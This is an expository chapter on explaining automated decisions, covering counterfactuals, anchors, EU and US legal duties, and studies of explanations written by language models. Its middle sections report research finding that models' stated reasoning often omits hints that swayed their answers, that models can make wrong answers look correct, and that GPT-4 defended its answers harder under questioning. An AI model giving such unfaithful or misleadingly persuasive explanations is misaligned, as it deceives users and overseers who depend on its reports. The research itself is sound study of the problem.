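A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would have got them the loan, and has little use for a breakdown of how much each input contributed to the score. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000.

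A counterfactual explanation has the general form "The model returned score $p$ because certain features had the values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$. If they had instead had the values $v_1', v_2', \ldots$, and every other feature had stayed the same, it would have returned $p'$." The outcome the applicant wanted is the foil in Miller's sense. A company can provide this explanation without disclosing how its model works, and the applicant doesn't need to understand the model to use the explanation.

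The idea comes from philosophers' work on knowledge. Wachter and colleagues count a fact as an explanation of a person's belief if changing the fact would end the belief, however foolish the belief is. If someone trusts a colleague because he is a Capricorn, his star sign explains the trust, though it has no bearing on his honesty. Likewise, a counterfactual about a loan describes a change that would alter the model's decision, but not necessarily one that would make the applicant a safer borrower.

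### Searching for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and alters the input. It looks for a case $x'$ that brings the output close to a target $y'$ while staying close to the real case $x$:

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two cases, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing the target. In practice, the program finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$ and, if the output is not close enough to the target, raises $\lambda$ and tries again. The search can get stuck on a solution that is better only than those near it, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

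In the loan model, 0.8 is the only score high enough for approval, so it is the target. Let each changed fact add 1 to the distance. For the applicant with a high income and a short credit history, the answer is a long history. The applicant with neither fact is harder to help. The last two columns give the total that the program tries to minimize:

| Change | New score | Total at $\lambda = 5$ | Total at $\lambda = 6$ |
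|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| One fact | 0.3 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Both facts | 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At $\lambda = 5$ the program leaves the applicant unchanged, which doesn't help, and at $\lambda = 6$ it changes both facts. No value of $\lambda$ makes changing only one fact the best option. Weld and Bansal mention the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people prefer explanations with one clause, even when a compound explanation is more probable. A lender that catered to this preference would mention only one of the two facts.

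With real features, the program has to compare pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

If incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000 and credit histories by four years, then £15,000 more income and six more years of history each count as 1.5. The measure reflects how much people differ from one another, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a person to change their income or credit history. Wachter and colleagues describe it as a sensible first choice that developers should refine for each use.

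The formula adds up the differences without squaring them. If it squared them, two half-sized changes would add half as much to the total as one full-sized change, so the program would favor explanations that spread small changes over many features.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its features are race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam. They asked what would give each student an average predicted grade. These are the answers for one white student with a below-average prediction:

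| Distance measure | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (The student's real values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Plain differences, divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American GPAs usually stop at about 4, so the first answer is useless, although it correctly describes what the network would do with a GPA of 8.4. The last answer changes only one feature and is the easiest to explain.

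The program also proposed impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0, where 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The researchers fixed this by running it once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. In a second test, on diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage, they kept every feature within the range found in the training data. Such a limit rules out a GPA of 8.4 but still allows impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history.

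A particular person may be unable to make even a plausible change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals and considering which features the person can change. One applicant might be able to find a guarantor, while another might prefer to borrow less.

### Why true counterfactuals can be bad advice

A counterfactual describes the lender's current model. The applicant who needs a long credit history will come back in a few years, and by then the lender may have replaced that model or changed its rules. If the lender has raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85, an applicant who scores 0.8 will be rejected despite having done everything the lender asked.

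A counterfactual that makes the smallest possible change is especially fragile because the search stops close to the target. In the diabetes test, Wachter and colleagues aimed for a risk score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they report scored 0.51. A slightly different model could easily move such a case back across the threshold. A lender can look for counterfactuals that clear the threshold by some margin, though the applicant would then have to change more. It could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

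Advice can fail even if the model stays the same, because changing one feature often changes others. Suppose an applicant scores 0.4, and £5,000 more income would add the 0.1 she needs. If she gets that income by moving to a new employer, she may lose the 0.2 the model gives for more than two years in the same job, which would leave her with 0.3. Some changes cannot happen on their own. For example, gaining five years of credit history also means getting five years older.

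Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignores such causal links. They defend the omission by arguing that building an accurate causal model and explaining it to the public would be extremely hard. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, and a record can be wrong in one feature alone. If a clerk typed £30,000 instead of £50,000, correcting the entry leaves everything else the same, and the applicant learns that she was refused the loan because of the mistake. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to challenge a decision, but it doesn't make them reliable as advice. For advice, Wachter and colleagues suggest combining changes that belong together, such as a new income and a new career, which requires some of the causal knowledge they hoped to do without.

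A model with dozens of features usually has many counterfactuals for the same person, and the company chooses which ones the person sees. A lender could recommend whichever change earns it the most money, such as buying the lender's own payment insurance, and leave out a change that would embarrass it.

The law school results include an embarrassing change. For both black students whose results Wachter and colleagues report, the closest counterfactual combined a higher exam score with being white, while race never changed for the three white students. The network's predictions therefore depended on race, though Wachter and colleagues note that this doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

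People can't change their race, so a program limited to changes a person can make would leave race out, and its counterfactuals would presumably involve a higher exam score instead. The black students would get more usable advice but lose the evidence that race had counted against them. Someone deciding whether to contest a decision needs counterfactuals that include features they can't change.

### Anchors: what is enough to keep the decision

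A counterfactual describes a change that is enough to reverse a decision. An *anchor* is a rule that describes what is enough to keep it. The case at hand satisfies the rule, and the model gives nearly all other cases that satisfy it the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule $A$ for a case $x$ by two numbers:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z)=f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ satisfies } A)$$

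A rule must have high precision, commonly at least 95%. Among the rules that qualify, the program selects the one with the highest coverage. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the model on altered cases that satisfy the rule.

Suppose again that the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common. For the applicant with a high income and a short history, "short history" is an anchor for refusal, with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. For the approved applicant, "high income" alone has a precision of only 50%, so the anchor must include both "high income" and "long history", and it covers 25% of applicants.

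The applicant with a low income and a short history has two anchors, because each of these guarantees a refusal. The applicant must change both to get the loan, so the counterfactual needs two changes. If the program reports only one anchor, the applicant won't find out about the other obstacle.

An anchor can keep people from wasting effort. Someone who learns that the lender refuses every applicant with a short history knows that a raise won't help. A loan officer can also use the rule to predict decisions on other applicants, which is hard to do from one person's counterfactual. But the applicant can't learn from an anchor which changes would be enough for approval.

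Precision also depends on who the other applicants are. If 96% of them have a long history, whatever their income, then "high income" is an anchor for approval with a precision of 96%. The rule is wrong for every applicant with a high income and a short history, but there are too few of them to lower the average much. Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance using sets of features that are like anchors but allow no exceptions.

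### Explaining a decision with similar past cases

A lender can also explain a decision by showing similar earlier applicants and what happened to them. These cases contain a lot of detail, so a loan officer may notice that a supposedly similar applicant was a student with a temporary job and conclude that the comparison is poor.

As with counterfactuals, the distance measure determines which cases count as similar. The applicant with only a high income differs by one fact from a refused applicant with neither fact in their favour, and from an approved applicant with both. The refusal looks natural compared with the first case and harsh compared with the second. If both facts count equally, distance alone is no reason to prefer either comparison.

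The approved applicant in the second comparison is also a counterfactual, with realistic values because they come from a real person. But in a model with many features, the closest approved person may differ from the applicant in far more ways than are needed to change the decision.

Similar cases don't show which features mattered. They also don't show how the model reached its prediction unless it predicts by comparing cases, as some of the image models that Rudin favours do. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a similar refused applicant is evidence that the lender has been consistent, but it could have been wrong both times.

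### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR nonetheless contained no binding right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only once, in recital 71 of the preamble. A year later, Weld and Bansal wrote that the GDPR did grant citizens such a right.

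The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the matter in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation she later received was easy to understand, but according to the Vienna court that referred the case, it showed very good credit standing when the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy.

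The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. Its main reason was that people have a right to contest automated decisions and can't do so effectively without understanding them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this duty, since neither is concise and intelligible.

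The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. It suggests that a company could tell them to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the court presents it as one suitable option rather than a requirement.

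A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's protected data, so it could affect a lender that wanted to explain a decision by citing similar past customers.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that credit scoring can itself be an automated decision. A credit agency might otherwise argue that it only supplies a score and that the lender decides. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a law firm's briefing, discusses the ruling.

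The law blog Data Protection Report finds it unclear what companies must provide when even the developers may not fully understand how a model reaches its decisions. It warns that counterfactuals may be expensive to produce and still only approximate. But a developer can check any counterfactual by running the altered case through the model. This check doesn't show whether a smaller change would have worked, but the lender doesn't have to claim that none would. A surrogate such as LIME's fits the judgment less well, because it describes a different calculation from the one the company applied.

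### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the last word. Under the current text of the provision, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR will probably remain the main source of the right for fully automated refusals.

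Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the draft of that regulation, explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody owes an explanation under Article 86 before then.

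The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. On this wording, a lender could keep using an old scoring system after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must make the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law imposes a narrower duty, which applies whether or not a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets this to mean the principal reasons, but does not require a specific number of them.

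America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a trade association's guide, quotes the detailed requirements. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

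In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the CFPB (2022) told lenders that the duty to give reasons for a refusal still applies when they use complex algorithms. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI may not choose reasons from the bureau's sample form when none of them accurately explains the refusal.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular and other guidance documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The bureau also decided not to enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

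Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the regulation behind it. In August 2026 the bureau's official interpretation still required lenders to disclose their principal reasons, so a lender that uses a black-box model has to work out what those reasons are.

### Which explanations would meet each duty

The table applies the wording of the three rules to the loan applicant with a high income and a short history. For Article 86, it assumes the provision has taken practical effect. Courts and regulators may read the rules differently.

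| What the lender provides | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below 0.5" | No | No | No |
| A complex formula for the score | No | Unlikely | No |
| "Length of credit history" | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Shapley values | Only with a plain account of which data the lender used and how | Only with an account of the score's role | Yes, if the lender names the principal reasons from them |
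| An anchor: "We refuse all applicants with a short history" | Unlikely, as it omits the use of income | Only with an account of the score's role | Yes |
| A counterfactual: "With a long history, you would have got the loan" | Only with a plain account of which data the lender used and how | Only with an account of the score's role | Yes |
| Similar past cases | Unlikely | Unlikely | No, unless the lender also names the reasons |

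Under Article 86, the lender itself has to describe the score's role. The methods in this table explain the model, but none of them can show whether the loan officer followed the score automatically or weighed it against other evidence.

The counterfactual meets Regulation B here because the loan model is simple. With more features, a true counterfactual can point to the wrong reason for a refusal. Suppose missed payments lower an applicant's score by 0.3 and a slightly low income lowers it by 0.05, leaving her at 0.45. The smallest change that would get her the loan is a small raise, so the counterfactual points to income, but the principal reason is the missed payments. A lender that reported only the missed payments would comply with Regulation B, and she might never learn that a small raise would have been enough.

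## Written explanations from language models

A lender that must explain a refusal to an applicant in plain language could have a language model write the explanation. A *language model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text one word or word fragment at a time, using probabilities that it calculates from all the text so far. Unlike a chart of Shapley values, it can explain a decision in everyday words and answer an applicant's questions, such as what "credit history" covers. But it writes just as fluently when it has no information about how the decision was made. The Austrian phone customer in the previous section received an explanation that was easy to understand but contradicted the assessment it was supposed to explain.

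A language model's "explanation" can mean either details that support its answer or an account of how it reached that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use the word for supporting details, and note that these need not describe how the model arrived at the answer. Such details are useful to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is true, but someone contesting a refusal needs to know what led to it, even if the model can argue that the refusal was reasonable.

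### How the text relates to the computation

When a language model answers a question and then explains its answer, it generates the explanation from both the question and the answer. It can reuse some of the intermediate numbers it calculated while answering, but the explanation does not have to describe them. The same model will also write reasons for an answer that someone else has chosen. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that models asked to explain a wrong answer could make it look correct to both people and other models, often by reframing the question or presenting only the details that suited the answer.

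Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, because the model computes the answer from all the text before it. For example, a model that writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 can add those two numbers to get 17 × 24. But the answer can also depend on something in the question that the reasoning never mentions, so the reasoning may be an incomplete explanation even when the model uses it.

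A language model can also put another model's attributions into words. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) describes a program that does this for neural networks that detect faults in power systems and predict the energy use of buildings. The program runs LIME and SHAP, then gives a language model a structured summary of the most influential features and the direction of their effects. The language model writes five points for readers without technical training, on topics such as the main findings and possible biases.

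The language model in this arrangement receives no information about the black box beyond the summary. For the loan applicant with a high income and a long credit history, SHAP gives each fact 0.3. A language model might write: "Your income and your credit history counted equally. A high income means you can absorb unexpected costs, and a long history shows that you repay reliably." The first sentence restates the attributions, and a simple program could check it. The second may well be true of borrowers, but it comes from neither the attributions nor the lender's model, which consists of four scores. Like a human reader, the language model could also mistake the share of 0.3 for the amount the score would drop if the applicant's income fell.

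Nanduri and colleagues report nearly perfect fidelity, but their measure for SHAP compares the sum of the SHAP values with the network's output. Shapley values have to add up to the output anyway, so a high score is little evidence that each share is right, and the measure doesn't cover the prose. Even prose that readers rate highly may not be useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations of this kind, which had scored well for quality, on five tasks. In four of the tasks, the text did not significantly improve accuracy. In one of these, the explanations raised confidence, but so did filler text with no real information, so the content did not cause the increase. In the fifth task, accuracy fell from 30% to 15%, perhaps because a coherent story hid that the underlying model was failing. Language models stood in for human users throughout, so these results only suggest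 what might happen with people.

### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers usually can't read the reasons for an answer from a network's parameters, so they test the stated reasons indirectly. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with an addition that ought not to matter, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the remark probably swayed it, and the researchers check whether the remark appears in the model's explanation. For example, if the remark changes 50 answers out of 200 and appears in 10 of those 50 explanations, the disclosure rate is 20%, because the 150 unchanged answers are excluded.

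*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, reports tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, the researchers gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote reasoning to support it. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". The model correctly linked the phrase to football's 18-yard box when the examples had no such pattern, but when they did, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf and that the sentence was therefore implausible. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting answers that had been swayed, and only one mentioned the influence.

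By 2025, developers were training models specifically to reason at length before answering, and some hoped this would make the reasoning more complete. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* describes how researchers at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space didn't explain the omissions.

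These rates are much higher than one in 426, but the hints and models were different, so the increase doesn't measure progress. Newer models have since replaced all four, and a rate for one model and one kind of hint doesn't carry over to another. The tests also cover only influences that the researchers thought to plant. An explanation that mentions a hint may still misstate how much it mattered. If the hint is left out, the other stated reasons may still be true, because the hint may have changed the answer only when those reasons left the choice close.

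A lender could run the same test on its own system by changing only the name on an application. If the decision changes but the written reasons still cite income, the explanation has left out the effect of the name, which is what the applicant would most want to know about.

Another way to test written reasoning is to edit it and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others. This may be because models can solve some problems without intermediate steps but write them anyway. Reasoning text is probably a better guide to a model's computation on problems it can't solve without those steps.

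An incomplete explanation can still be informative. In the experiments by Hong and Roth described earlier, a model's explanation of one answer helped stand-in users predict its answers to related questions. An explanation does well on that test if it describes the model's usual behaviour. But a planted hint is an unusual influence that a sensible-sounding justification would leave out.

### Right and wrong answers, with and without explanations

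Few users will run tests like these before accepting an answer. To find out how users treat written explanations, Kim and colleagues had 308 American adults answer eight difficult yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of its answers were right, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Half of the responses included a paragraph of explanation and half included three links to sources, so some had both and some had neither. The researchers produced the texts with ChatGPT and got the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but could not search the web themselves.

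| Theta's response | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong, and made them more confident in their own answers, including the wrong ones. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with explanations but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so participants evidently couldn't tell a sound justification from an unsound one on questions like these.

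The average accuracy still rose by about three points, because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. If Theta were right nine times in ten and the effects stayed the same, explanations would raise accuracy by more, from about 63% to 72%. But a person who accepted every answer without reading further would score 90%. The gain comes from people agreeing more often with a model that is usually right, which they could do without an explanation.

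The study made the task harder for participants by using questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, which is why participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations. The researchers also made it harder by asking ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answers were correct, though they found these explanations similar to what it wrote when simply asked the questions.

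Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the model's answer was yes, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the whole continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of these self-contradictory responses, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions helped participants reject wrong answers, but they arose by chance in only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

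### A recommendation alone, or with a written rationale

The questions in that experiment had answers that anyone could look up, but many decisions at work don't. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 from its wider community, judged whether 48 real entries to a competition on fair access to healthcare were good enough for the next round.

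The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. Lane and colleagues describe such rationales as plausible narratives that fit the model's output. The rationales did not show how GPT-4 had reached its recommendations.

Screeners who had help from GPT-4 were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who worked alone. When GPT-4 objected on objective criteria, which concern verifiable facts, adding a written rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed its recommendation. When it objected on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they had a rationale. Experts were no more resistant than the others. Screeners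 can check a factual objection against the application, but they have much less evidence for judging a well-written argument that an idea isn't innovative enough.

The researchers later examined whether following GPT-4 led to better decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than alone, and that adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. A newer abstract, which the research group TECHNIS published for a talk in November 2026, compares the screeners' decisions with those of independent experts and reports that bare recommendations improved them, but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject when it came with a rationale, so they turned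 down more entries that the experts would have kept.

The two analyses differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI at all, but in neither did adding the rationale to a recommendation improve decisions. Nobody yet knows which of the 48 projects will succeed, so a "wrong" rejection here means one that the experts disagreed with. How much harm the rationale does depends on the task. Rejecting too many projects is a problem in a competition meant to find unusual ideas, but a team looking for fraud might welcome the extra caution.

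Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern in a large classification experiment. Written explanations of varying persuasiveness made no meaningful difference to people's accuracy compared with a plain prediction, but they increased reliance on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Showing people the model's reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Explaining Too Much* compared three displays: the answer alone, the full reasoning followed by the answer, and the answer beside a summary of the reasoning. Summaries made people trust the system and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their performance. With a model that produced wordy reasoning, people who saw all of it did worse than those who saw only the answer. Participants in every group greatly overestimated how well they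 had done.

### When the reader can check the argument

Some written explanations do help, and these are ones that readers can check for themselves. Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus found that people solved logic problems written in words more accurately with a language model's explanations than with explanations by human experts or the model's estimated probability of being right. People also recovered from the AI's errors most often with the language model's explanations. A logic problem contains everything readers need to judge the argument, so they can test each step against the premises.

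In a much-quoted result from the same study that points in the other direction, people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes with a written explanation and 37.5% with only the probability. This result is weaker than it looks. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) notes that the researchers revised the paper in August 2026 and now report that error recovery did not differ significantly among the four kinds of support they compared. They also dropped the original title, "The Persuasion Paradox", and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

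Readers with enough knowledge may have a similar advantage. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports a study in which explanations from a language model did not improve physicians' diagnoses significantly more than the AI's prediction alone did. But with the explanations, the physicians' confidence more accurately reflected whether they were right. That has some value even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order another test.

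*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked with AI teammates in a tournament. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The players could check those clues against the question and their own knowledge. The confidence scores were much less useful, because when the humans and an AI disagreed, choosing the more confident side would have worked little better than chance.

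The players still judged explanations imperfectly. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were signs that an AI was right, but quotations and superficial resemblance to the question swayed the players more. The researchers also didn't assign explanations at random. The 16 AI systems wrote their own, and the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways too. Even so, this is a more realistic test than most, since the players cared about winning and lost points for wrong answers.

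### Follow-up questions and links

Users can ask a language model follow-up questions about its explanation, which they can't do with a bar chart. Before running their larger experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Each participant answered three questions, then tried again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Participants gave the same final answer on 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose on 19 attempts and fell on eight, so the follow-ups more often made them surer of their answer than changed it, though the sample is too small for this to be more than tentative evidence.

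Questioning a language model can also elicit more persuasion. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check GPT-4's work by questioning it. The harder they pushed, the more intensely its replies defended the original answer. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may respond differently, but a reply from the model being checked is still not independent evidence.

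An explanation can make people less inclined to ask follow-up questions, even when the answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' large experiment, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65.3% of the wrong answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources, but only 27.6% of those that came with an explanation alone. The explanations had answered their questions, or at least left them feeling that they had.

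Links to sources take the user outside the model's own text, and in that experiment they were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers while increasing agreement with right ones. They worked partly because the sources were good. The researchers confirmed that the pages existed and were relevant, and found them generally accurate, which isn't true of every link a language model produces. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, participants who opened at least one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

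## Checking an explanation against the model

The previous section described tests that plant a hint in a question and check whether a language model's written reasons mention it. Attributions are easier to test because they imply predictions about how the model will respond to changes, and anyone who can run the model can check those predictions against its outputs. A developer should run five checks before showing users an explanation, though all five can mislead.

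### How well the surrogate fits

For LIME and similar methods, the developer starts by measuring how closely the surrogate follows the black box on altered copies of the case. The fit is often mediocre. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions for 120 people in the Adult income data. The median $R^2$ was 0.545. About a fifth of the explanations had an $R^2$ below 0.5, so the surrogate left more than half of the variation in the forest's outputs unexplained.

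A good score applies only to the neighbourhood and the kind of alteration that the developer chose. When Patel turned on LIME's default setting, which sorts each numerical feature into four ranges, the median rose to about 0.62. But those surrogates describe the effect of being in a range, such as the youngest quarter of people, and can't show the effect of one more year of age.

SHAP needs a different test, because its shares always add up to the right total, even when individual shares are wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a measure called *infidelity* that works for any attribution:

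$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a change that the tester subtracts from the input $x$. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the drop in the score that the attributions imply, and the square bracket holds the actual drop. Lower values are better. For the loan applicant with a high income and a long history, two sets of attributions give these results:

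| Change | Actual drop | Drop implied by 0.3 per fact | Drop implied by 0.5 per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income becomes low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| History becomes short | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Which explanation has the lower infidelity depends on the changes the tester makes. If the tester changes one fact at a time, assigning 0.5 to each fact gives an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley values of 0.3 give 0.04. If the tester always changes both facts, the Shapley values give zero and the values of 0.5 give 0.16.

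### Removing the features that are supposed to matter

For the second check, the developer removes features from the input and measures how much the model's score drops. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the features the explanation ranks as most important are removed, and it should be large. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those features are kept, and it should be small.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being negative. The review contains the words "dreadful", "awful" and "slow", and if all three were removed the probability would be 0.50. "Slow" adds 0.10. Either "dreadful" or "awful" adds 0.35 on its own, but the two together also add only 0.35.

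| Words in the explanation | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.95 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| slow | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| dreadful, awful | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "slow" above "dreadful" because removing "dreadful" changes nothing when "awful" is still there to produce the same effect. Sufficiency reverses the order. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that a developer has to justify the choice of measure by what the explanation is for. They also examined an American bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in its refusal notices, and found that the legal setting supported some of the bank's choices and left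 others open.

The last row scores well on both measures because it treats the two interchangeable words as a group. More generally, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

Removal also creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way classified 63.53% of such photographs correctly. Much of the information therefore remained, and most of the first network's drop came from the altered photographs being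 unlike its training data.

A *heat map* ranks the pixels in a picture by colouring each one according to its importance to the prediction. Hooker and colleagues proposed a test of these rankings called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, then trains new networks on what is left. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Three basic heat-map methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy versions of a heat map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

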